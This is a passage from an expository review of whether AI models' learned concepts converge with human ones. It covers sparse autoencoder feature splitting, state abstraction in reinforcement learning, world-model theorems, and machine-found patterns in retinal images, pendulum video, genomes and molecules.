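
Leask and colleagues found that many features in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of features in the smaller ones, but others were entirely new. Some features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which cannot be explained by a single feature splitting into finer ones. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the dictionaries to break features into parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

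Leask and colleagues illustrate the mixing with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine, including one for blue squares. In this example, each new category fits inside one old colour and one old shape, so merging the right three features gives back "blue". They allow that some of the real features may instead be intermediate between old ones, and these could be like the group {3, 4}, which belongs to neither half.

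It is also unclear how much of this comes from the language model. Suppose two features at right angles, "blue" and "square", are each active with strength 1. A common form of the penalty adds up the strengths, giving a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing in the combined direction can describe the same activity with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If the dictionary has room, training will favour this combined feature even if the language model always handles colour and shape separately.

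*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes this argument precise. In an ideal dictionary of this type, no feature can be active only when some other feature is. A general base64 feature therefore cannot coexist with a feature for digits in base64. The general feature has to split, whether or not the language model represents both levels. Dorrell also shows that a large enough ideal dictionary keeps dividing its categories until every separate direction in the data has its own feature. Splitting therefore has no natural end point that would reveal the model's true concepts.

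The data used to train the dictionary matter too. Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders met the conditions for an ideal dictionary on the data they were trained on, but increasingly failed them on less similar data. In all these comparisons, the language model stays the same while the dictionary describing it grows. A feature splitting in a larger dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that a larger language model would split the corresponding concept.

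## Whether broader goals make learners agree on what matters

In the pixel game described earlier, a learner needed the categories "top half" and "bottom half" for one goal and "rim" and "centre" for another. A learner that might be given either goal needs all four. If capable learners have enough goals, perhaps they all end up keeping much the same information, even if no two have exactly the same goals. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by pursuing rewards, has precise definitions for testing this idea.

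### States that an agent can treat as the same

Researchers usually describe an agent's world as a Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k for some γ below 1.

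Suppose the world is a 4 × 4 grid. At each step the agent stays put or moves one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The goal is to spend time in the easternmost column, so the agent earns a point for every step it begins there.

A state abstraction is a grouping of states that the agent may treat as the same. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) explains that an agent that merges two states must act the same way in both, so a coarser grouping always gives it less control. A careless grouping can also make the world look unpredictable. If the agent merges the two westernmost columns because neither earns points, a move east sometimes takes it out of the group and sometimes doesn't, depending on which column it started in.

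Bisimulation avoids this problem by merging states only if they give the same rewards and, for every action, the same probability of moving to each group. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping and splits it as little as possible to meet the condition on probabilities. On the grid, we can start by separating the cells that earn points (column 4) from those that don't. Moving east leads to column 4 from column 3 but not from columns 1 and 2, so column 3 becomes its own group. Column 2 then separates from column 1 for the same reason. The process stops there, with four groups instead of 16 cells. Moving north or south never changes the column, so the agent's model can leave out rows.

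### A ladder of groupings

An agent can often discard more than bisimulation allows. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of grouping, from the most cautious to the most aggressive. A companion paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises what each one guarantees. The table includes Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action through trial and error.

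| What the grouping preserves | What it can discard | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the chances of moving between groups (bisimulation) | Anything that never affects rewards | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Differences in dynamics that change no policy's value | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
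| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | How well worse policies would do | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| The best action and its value | How much worse the other actions are | Finds the best policy | May never settle, but its top-ranked actions are still the best ones |
| The best action only | How much anything is worth | Can fail | Can fail |

The grid shows why a grouping that preserves only the best action can fail. Moving east is a best action in every cell, so this grouping merges all 16 cells into one. An agent using it could store the rule "always go east" but could not discover the rule by planning, because in its model every action leads back to the same group for the same average reward.

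Walsh and colleagues give an example that separates the last three rows of the table. An agent moves around a grid in which each state also has a numerical colour and a counter. The agent can raise either number, but doing so only loses it points. Raising the counter always loses one point, while raising the colour loses more the higher the colour already is. Preserving the value of every action requires the agent to track the colour, because the penalty for raising the colour depends on its current value. Preserving only the best action and its value lets the agent ignore the colour and keep its two coordinates. Preserving only the best action leaves just one coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone gives a bad policy.

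These definitions all require exact matches, but in realistic worlds no two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that an agent can still behave almost optimally when it groups states that are only nearly identical.

### A second goal on the same grid

Now suppose a different agent on the 4 × 4 grid earns its points in the northernmost row. By the same reasoning, its coarsest bisimulation consists of the four rows. The two agents share a world and each has four groups, but neither grouping is a refinement of the other, and knowing a cell's column gives no information about its row.

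An agent that has to plan for both goals needs the common refinement of the two groupings, the coarsest grouping that keeps every distinction either one makes. Here that is the full set of 16 cells. Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule to prepare an agent for new tasks, keeping a feature if any task seen so far needs it. They warn that this can leave out something important if there were few earlier tasks or the new one is unusual.

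More goals help only if they are about different things. A learner with a hundred goals that all concern east and west would still not need to track which row it is in. If every cell had a lamp that flickered at random, and no goal depended on the lamps, the learner would not need to track them however many goals it had.

The effect also depends on how much the agent stores. An agent that stores only the best actions can serve both goals without tracking its position, by following the rule "always go east" for one and "always go north" for the other. But if people can send it to any of the 16 cells, even this agent has to distinguish all of them, because for any two cells there is some destination for which no single action is best in both.

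So sufficiently varied goals do push different learners towards the same grouping. In the limit, with a separate reward for every state, the only grouping that serves all the goals is one that merges no states, which is no longer an abstraction. The learners agree because they have all kept everything, and real learners don't have the capacity to do that. They still have to decide what to drop, as in the compression theories of the previous section, and each learner's decision will depend on which of its many goals matter most.

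### What a model for one goal can get wrong

An agent that plans needs a model that predicts the results of its actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment and may describe different parts at different levels of detail. The theory of value equivalence formalizes this idea.

Let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as the value of being there. To look one step ahead under a policy π, an agent computes

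T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π chooses in s and S′ is the state that follows. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the right answer to this calculation for all of them. The model can be wrong about everything else.

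They also proved how quickly the set of acceptable models shrinks as the requirements grow. The 4 × 4 grid has 16 states and 5 actions, so a table of its transition probabilities contains 16 × 5 × 15 = 1,200 free numbers. If a model has to be right for all policies and for k independent functions, at most 80 × (16 − k) numbers remain free. Two functions leave up to 1,120 free, and 16 leave none, in which case only the true table is acceptable. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no constraint, as with the hundred goals about east and west.

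A single goal leaves a model much more freedom. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) considers models that only have to give the right value for each policy. If some feature of the world has no effect on those values, a model can assign it any behaviour. On the grid, a model for the first goal could swap north and south, or predict a jump to a random row at every step. It would still give the right value for every policy that ignores rows, and planning with it would produce the best policy.

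The 2021 paper connects this theory to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searches through possible moves using the real rules of the game, whereas MuZero searches using a model it learns. That model is trained to predict only future rewards, values and the actions that the search will favour, not the next board or screen. Under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also brings its model closer to value equivalence.

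In practice, the model falls well short even of that. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It then compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions earned. The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead but got steadily worse over longer horizons, even for the agent's own policy. They were also worse for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

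This greatly affected planning. MuZero's policy network normally suggests promising moves to the search. When He and colleagues removed these suggestions and let the search explore freely, planning with the learned model partly worked on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. They concluded that the suggestions normally keep the search in the region where the model is accurate.

MuZero is therefore good evidence that an agent can perform well with a poor model of its world. It is weaker evidence about the effect of having only one goal, because He and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar actions rather than unfamiliar goals. The models did poorly partly because the agents had rarely tried those actions, which might also hurt a model trained for a broader purpose. He and colleagues suspect that a model trained to reconstruct its observations would generalise better from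 limited data, but they didn't test one.

### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

If the goals are varied and long enough, an agent cannot perform well without an accurate model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, so it never chooses at random.

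A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the north-east corner, then the south-west corner", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching what it does. Suppose one cell of the grid is slippery, so that a move east from it succeeds with probability p = 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know p tells the agent to try the move ten times and to bet on either at most r successes or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets. For r = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a perfect agent bets on more than six. For r = 7, the chance of more than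 seven is only 38%, so it switches to betting on at most seven. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Using more than ten attempts would narrow the range.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.034 at a depth of 401, so halving the bound takes about four times the depth. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 could be nearly five times P, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that transition.

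Depth is essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

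### Weaker assumptions and partial competence

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that see only part of their world. In both cases the error still shrinks at the rate 1/√n if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent with δ of one half could choose between the two bets by coin toss every time, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

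A separate result in the paper gives a faster rate, log n / n, for deterministic agents, and needs much simpler goals. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences, while a single goal in the original proof can combine an enormous number. On the slippery cell, for example, the agent might choose between succeeding several times in a row and failing once. Three successes in a row have a 34% chance, one failure 30%, and four successes in a row 24%. A perfect agent therefore chooses three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes. Those two choices show that the success probability p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

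Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is uniformly good at everything. They prove that if a suboptimal agent's actions depend only on its goal and current state, then for any δ below 1 it falls short of the guarantee on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore examine one transition at a time. If the agent does well on the goals that test a particular transition, the error in its estimate for that transition is at most of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, though the rest of its model may be completely wrong. For example, the success of an agent that fills in web forms may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in.

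The new bound is tighter at moderate depths. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and a depth of about 100, it gives 0.032, compared with 0.068 for the original bound. But its δ term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so at a depth of 10,000 the original bound is tighter if the agent does achieve δ = 0.1 on every goal. The procedure of Lu and colleagues also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only be used to check an agent against a world that is already known.

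Their result suggests that breadth matters when it includes goals that depend on a transition's probability, because an agent that is good at those goals reveals an accurate value for that probability through its behaviour. The proofs use unusual goals, such as trying a slippery step 100 times and succeeding at most 70 times, which few people would give a robot. Ordinary long tasks may also require accurate probabilities, as Richens and colleagues expect, but nobody has proved which ones do.

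### Whose states?

All these theorems start from a fixed list of states, and the experimenter defines the goals in terms of that list. The method then recovers the probabilities of moving between those states, but it can't show which variables the agent uses internally. Suppose one agent on the grid keeps track of its column x and row y, while another keeps track of its diagonals, x + y and x − y. Either pair of numbers identifies the cell, so the two agents can make the same choices, and the experimenter would recover the same table of probabilities from both. Chan and colleagues found the same gap in the argument for natural abstractions.

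Richens and colleagues say that their algorithm recovers the environment's real dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them, and that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They add that the same algorithm would recover those beliefs if the agent's choices were nearly optimal according to them. Even then, the beliefs would be about states the experimenter defined.

The theorems put some limit on how alien a capable agent can be. If people state a wide range of long goals in their own terms, and the agent is good at all of them, its behaviour must contain enough information to make predictions in those terms. As with natural latents, the guarantee covers only human concepts, not any further distinctions the agent draws.

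Cifuentes's extension to partly observed worlds shows that even that limit is weaker than it sounds. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, yet it can still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by placing the right bet and then moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It must know the odds to place the bet, but it doesn't have to recognise the slippery cell or be able to tell when it has reached a goal.

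This happens because the goals refer to the true states of the world. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. It is still an open question which parts of the world one could recover from such an agent.

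## Whether other sensors and non-human data give rise to concepts people lack

The theorems about general agents start from a list of states that people have drawn up. But a learner's sensors determine which states it can tell apart, and a machine's sensors may detect differences that no person can perceive. If a system with a colour camera can learn the concept "blue" while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera cannot, a machine that reads DNA or detects ultrasonic echoes might form concepts that people cannot acquire.

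### The tick and the bat

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a twig and lets go when she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a patch of bare skin and feeds. Nothing else around her makes a difference to her. Her closest equivalent of "mammal" is roughly "warm thing that smells of butyric acid".

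People can easily grasp the tick's category, because they can smell, feel or measure everything it depends on. Bats look like a harder case. Many find their way by calling and listening for the echoes. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that no amount of objective knowledge would let us know what this is like for the bat.

That is a claim about the bat's experience. It doesn't imply that people can't understand the structure sonar picks up, and Nagel didn't think it did. He imagined a Martian without eyesight who could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena, though not as people see them. We are in the Martian's position with sonar. An echo that returns after 12 milliseconds has travelled about 4.1 metres, so the object is about 2.1 metres away. If a hovering bat calls at 60,000 hertz and a moth flies towards it at 5 metres per second,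 the echo comes back nearly 1,800 hertz higher. Engineers use the same arithmetic in sonar and radar.

Anyone can predict a moth's path from measurements of a bat's echoes without knowing what echolocation feels like to the bat. If Nagel is right, we can't understand some facts about experience, but a learner's abstractions would be beyond us only if we also couldn't understand the structure in its data.

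### Colour for people who have never seen it

People who are blind from birth lack a sense that most people have, so their knowledge of colour is a test of how much of its structure can be learned without sight. They learn a good deal of it. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can reason about cause and effect where colour is involved. Blind people even share some associations that seem to come from looking at things. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

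Blind people acquire some other visual knowledge only in part. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared how blind and sighted people sort animals by appearance. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows for size, but only the sighted group ranked bears above cows. The paper also describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but ignored colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. By the tests for a representation given at the start, they had the information but did not use it for this task.

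*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other artefacts. The theory of natural latents would lead us to expect this. A banana's colour is related to its ripeness and taste, and a stop sign's to a traffic rule, so someone can learn about either colour without seeing it. The colour of a particular mug may be unrelated to anything else.

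Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people, who share their language and have already grouped colours under names and worked out what they are useful for. People might not be able to learn in the same way about a pattern that only a machine has detected, because nobody has yet named it or worked out its uses.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Doctors had been examining the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s without noticing that a man's looks different from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure, smoking and other traits. They then tested the networks on two further groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients.

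The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a network correctly picks out the man's photograph when given one from a man and one from a woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Clinicians who wrote no code later reached 0.93 with an automated training service and 84,743 photographs. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* reported a lower AUC of 0.80, using photographs from routine care of patients with many different eye diseases.

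It has been much harder to find out what the networks use. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered most, and for sex these maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such maps locate the information a network uses but don't identify it. They also came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that scored 0.97. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that used a BagNet, which judges small patches of an image separately and adds up the evidence, so that researchers can see what each patch contributed. The optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula, the centre of the retina, for "female". The researchers still could not tell which features of those areas were responsible.

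Eye doctors offered many guesses about how a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, including traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) tested a more serious one. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a pattern in the retina's light-sensitive cells. If their network relied on that pattern, it should have failed to recognise women with Turner syndrome, who have only one X. It classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea.

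Features that people can name explain part of the networks' success. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, report accuracies of 77.9% for people in their twenties and 80.4% for people over 40, but these figures are AUCs. Their formula's average scores for men and women (0.35 and 0.64, each with a standard deviation of 0.23) also imply an AUC of about 0.81, and only about 74% correct classifications. So the fair comparison is between AUCs of 0.78 or 0.80 for named features and 0.93 or 0.97 for networks, although the patient groups differed.

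Some of these features barely count as named. The formula for people over 40 combines 42 measurements. Six describe the angles of blood vessels, the position of the macula and the shape of the optic disc, and the other 36 are colour measurements at nine places on the retina. A person can understand each measurement, but nobody could weigh all 42 by eye.

Dieck and colleagues tried to teach people the difference with an online quiz. They had covered parts of the photographs, watched how their network's answer changed, and found that the angle between certain blood vessels was informative. The 210 people who finished the quiz learned to look for such signs and practised on 50 photographs, but averaged 54% on another 50, compared with 82.9% for the network.

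Delavari and colleagues had more success. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs, mapped the areas that mattered most to its answers, and used a program to alter sample photographs so that the network rated them more male or more female. From the results they listed 14 possible differences and measured each one in 100 new photographs. Nine appeared there, and five of those appeared again in another 400. Men's retinas had more branches and junctions in their blood vessels, a greater total length of vessel, more vessels in one quadrant, and a darker ring around the optic disc. After about 15 minutes of training on these signs, 26 ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% accuracy at picking the man from a pair of photographs, and 31 non-experts did just as well.

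Because the test used pairs, these percentages are directly comparable to an AUC. The network scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so people may have learned most of what it had learned. But that network was far weaker than the one with an AUC of 0.97, which was trained on hundreds of times as many photographs. Ipek Oruc, who led the work, concludes in the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* that more differences remain to be found.

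Dieck and colleagues suggest that the remaining features are "unknown or even unconceivable to us". So far, there is evidence only that they are unknown. The five verified differences are all weak, and even the strongest, the number of junctions, would identify the man in a man-woman pair only about 58% of the time. But about 80 independent differences of that strength would together be enough for an AUC of 0.97. Nobody knows whether the networks work this way. If they do, their concept of a male retina is unwieldy but consists entirely of ordinary anatomical features.

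Some of the signal may also be an artefact in Buckner's sense. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that a classifier was more likely to label an image "male" when the vessels beneath the retina were easier to see, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. A panel of experts suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. A network that relied on such a difference would have learned a peculiarity of the sample, not a general difference between the sexes.

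### State variables for a double pendulum

A double pendulum has a second arm that swings from the end of the first. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) investigated which numbers a network would find from video alone, without being given any physics.

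Each frame of the video contains 49,152 numbers, one for each of three colours at 128 × 128 pixels. The method reduces these in three steps:

- A network learns to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing everything through a narrower internal layer.
- An algorithm estimates how many independent quantities that layer contains. It counts how many data points lie within a distance r of a given point. If the points lie along a curve, doubling r doubles the count, and if they lie on a surface, it quadruples the count. In general, the count grows as r^d, where d is the number of independent quantities.
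- A second network compresses the layer into exactly d numbers, the system's "neural state variables".

The method correctly found four variables for the ordinary double pendulum and six for one with a stretchy arm. It had some human help, because Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reran the method and got unrounded estimates of 3.52 and 4.46, while its own newer method gave 4.02 and 6.00.

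The variables themselves were harder to recognise. When Columbia University announced the published version in 2022, Chen said that two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team had compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but none matched well.

The paper's results suggest that the network had represented familiar physical quantities in a different form, rather than discovered two new ones. Chen and colleagues trained another small network to estimate the familiar quantities from all four variables together. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two velocities. The four variables together therefore contained much of the usual information, even though two of them matched no familiar quantity individually.

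This can happen because a system's state variables are not unique. A learner could track the sum and difference of a gear's speed and temperature, and a network can likewise mix angles and velocities in any way that it can later undo. Training did not reward the network for keeping angles and velocities apart. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the variables learned without further constraints as "highly disorganized" and reports much more orderly ones when they were required to change smoothly. The variables in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* also change continuously over time, and they closely resemble the ones physicists use, so a modest change in training was enough to bring the machine's variables close to ours. For a single pendulum, one of them falls as the angle of the arm rises.

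Chen and colleagues suggest that machines with senses we don't have may discover "new kinds of fundamental variables that we cannot imagine". Their double pendulum experiment doesn't test this, because the network's input came from an ordinary colour camera. They also filmed flames and a lava lamp, which have no agreed short list of variables. A new variable is more likely to turn up in those systems, but it would also be harder to distinguish from a scrambled set of known ones.

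### Genomes, cells and proteins

No person perceives DNA directly, and people did not write it, so a model trained on genomes is further from human data than one trained on text or photographs. Evo 2 is one such model, trained on DNA from all domains of life. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire and the research organisation Arc Institute released for Evo 2. The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,768 features for a layer whose activity is 4,096 numbers. Earlier work had found that some features capture things biologists already knew about, such as prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA within a bacterium's genome.

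Researchers test whether a feature matches known biology by comparing where it is active with an existing map. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared features of a small DNA model with a map of the sites on human chromosome 14 where proteins that control genes attach. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 letters of DNA, 800 of them in such sites, and the sites contain 1,600 letters in all. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. The usual combined score, F1, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. Researchers must choose how high a score counts as a match.

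The share of features that match depends heavily on such choices, as counts from two other biological models show. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells, and found 82,525 features that were ever active across its 18 layers. Of these, 43,241 (52.4%) had at least one statistically significant match in five databases of gene functions and interactions. The share seems far higher for the protein model ESMC. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), all 16,384 of the model's features have a biological description, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 for catalysis.

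But GPT-5, a language model, wrote the ESMC descriptions and was asked to describe every feature, so having a complete set doesn't show that each description is right. In the Geneformer count, a significant match means only that a feature's genes overlap with a known group more than chance would predict, so the feature may also respond to much else. A feature without a match may still represent something that biologists know about but that is missing from all five databases.

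The 39,284 unmatched features in Geneformer therefore shouldn't all be counted as concepts people lack. Some probably reflect known biology that is missing from the databases, and some may reflect undiscovered biology. Others could be quirks of the experiment, since all the activity came from 2,000 cells of one laboratory cell line. The autoencoder could also have created some by splitting or combining the model's real concepts, as Dorrell's analysis of sparse dictionaries would predict. Comparing features with databases can't distinguish between these possibilities. An experiment might, if biologists changed the genes that a feature picks out and the cell responded as the feature predicted. That result would also give people a good start on understanding the feature.

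### Models of matter with different inputs

If different inputs led to different concepts, models given different descriptions of matter should organise it differently. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, tested this with 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models take a molecule as a line of text, such as "CCO" for ethanol, while others take the position of every atom in space. Some of the protein models take the sequence of amino acids, and others the folded shape.

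The researchers gave the models the same structures and checked whether two models placed the same structures close together. On small molecules, models that read text agreed substantially with models that receive atomic positions, and more closely than the best pairs of image and language models in earlier work. Protein models that read sequences agreed with those that read shapes nearly twice as strongly as the two kinds of small-molecule model did. Even general-purpose language models resembled the specialised text-based models when they received molecules in the same notation.

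Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors also had representations more like that of the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Nearly all the models' representations were about equally complex, needing about five independent quantities to describe a collection of small molecules and about ten for a more varied collection of materials.

These results favour the view that the world determines which abstractions are useful, but the inputs differed more in format than in content, so the comparison is not much like one between sight and sonar. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that the text notation contains effectively the same information as a diagram of a molecule's atoms and bonds. The small molecules in the test were also close to their most stable shapes, so the diagram largely determined the atoms' positions.

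Shared training data also explains some of the agreement. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, because a model with a more typical representation did much better on a broader test. Their explanation is plausible but rests on this one exception.

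The models' representations were also similar when their predictions were wrong. Edamadaka and colleagues tested models of materials on large molecules unlike anything most of the models had trained on. Nearly all predicted poorly, yet the information in their representations became more alike, because they all missed the same things. So similar representations are a sign that models have found real structure only if the models also predict well.

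The study compared the models with one another, not with people. The inputs, and the energies that many of the models learned to predict, came from human chemistry, so chemists may well be able to recognise the representation the models converge on. If they can't, convergence would mean that the best models share a concept people lack.

### New instruments and new concepts

People have used instruments to extend their senses for centuries, so defenders of natural abstractions can reply that a new sensor gives a learner more data but not necessarily an alien concept. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell noticed regular pulses in the readings of a new radio telescope. People can't sense radio waves, and nobody had a concept for what she had found. Within about a year, astronomers combined concepts they already had to explain the pulses as beams from spinning neutron stars.

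The three machine cases support this reply, because people could examine the data in all of them. Specialists had the same retinal photographs as the networks, anyone could watch the pendulum, and biologists can read out DNA as letters. The machines differed from people in that they could combine a very large number of signals, or in that nothing in their training led them to separate the signals the way people do. These cases show that a machine can form unfamiliar concepts without a new sense, but they don't show what a new sense would add.

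Even with the same instruments, a machine can use more readings at once than a person can, because a person has to view them on a display that shows only a little at a time. Some cameras record 200 bands of light for every point in a scene, but a screen can show only three at once, as red, green and blue, and there are more than 1.3 million ways to choose the three. If a useful pattern involves only three bands, software can find them and a person can then see the pattern. If it depends on all 200 together, no single three-band image will show it, though a formula with 200 terms could still describe it. In that case people could express the concept but would find it unwieldy, and the machine's advantage would come from how many readings it can use at once.

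## Whether human language and human data keep a model's concepts near ours

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and that text already describes the world in human categories. This could keep a model's concepts close to ours even if its hardware and capacity are nothing like a brain's.

### Why predicting text favours human distinctions

A language model learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token). If it gives probability p to the word that follows, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a story has made clear whether someone hurt a finger or a toe, and the next word will be "finger" or "toe". A model that keeps track of which it was has almost no loss, while one that treats fingers and toes as the same can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit. Because English writers distinguish fingers from toes, training pushes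 the model to do so too.

A distinction can help a model predict text even if the language has no separate words for it. Spanish uses "dedo" for both fingers and toes, but Spanish writers mention rings near one and shoes near the other, so a model trained only on Spanish would predict better if it kept them apart. In information bottleneck terms, the target Y is whatever people write next, and the best summary keeps everything that affects that text.

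That includes patterns no person has noticed. For example, small habits of punctuation and word choice might reveal what kind of source a document came from, and tracking them would improve a model's predictions, just as image classifiers gain accuracy from brightness differences too faint to see. A pattern that saves one bit every 10,000 words lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 bits per word. A small model can lower its loss more by using its capacity for other patterns, but a large one may learn this one too. So as models grow, we should expect them to learn both the rarer human distinctions and more distinctions that people don't draw.

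The pull towards human concepts may also weaken after this first stage of training. Developers often then train the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers or working code instead of for matching what a person would have written.

### Word ratings and brain activity

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, compared ratings of 766 Chinese nouns and verbs by twenty people and five language models. People and models followed the same instructions and rated the words on ten dimensions, including space, causality, emotion and animacy (roughly, how far a word concerns living things). The researchers ranked the models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 as the smallest through DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as the largest. On eight dimensions, models estimated to be larger gave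 ratings closer to the human ones. On emotion and animacy, any trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

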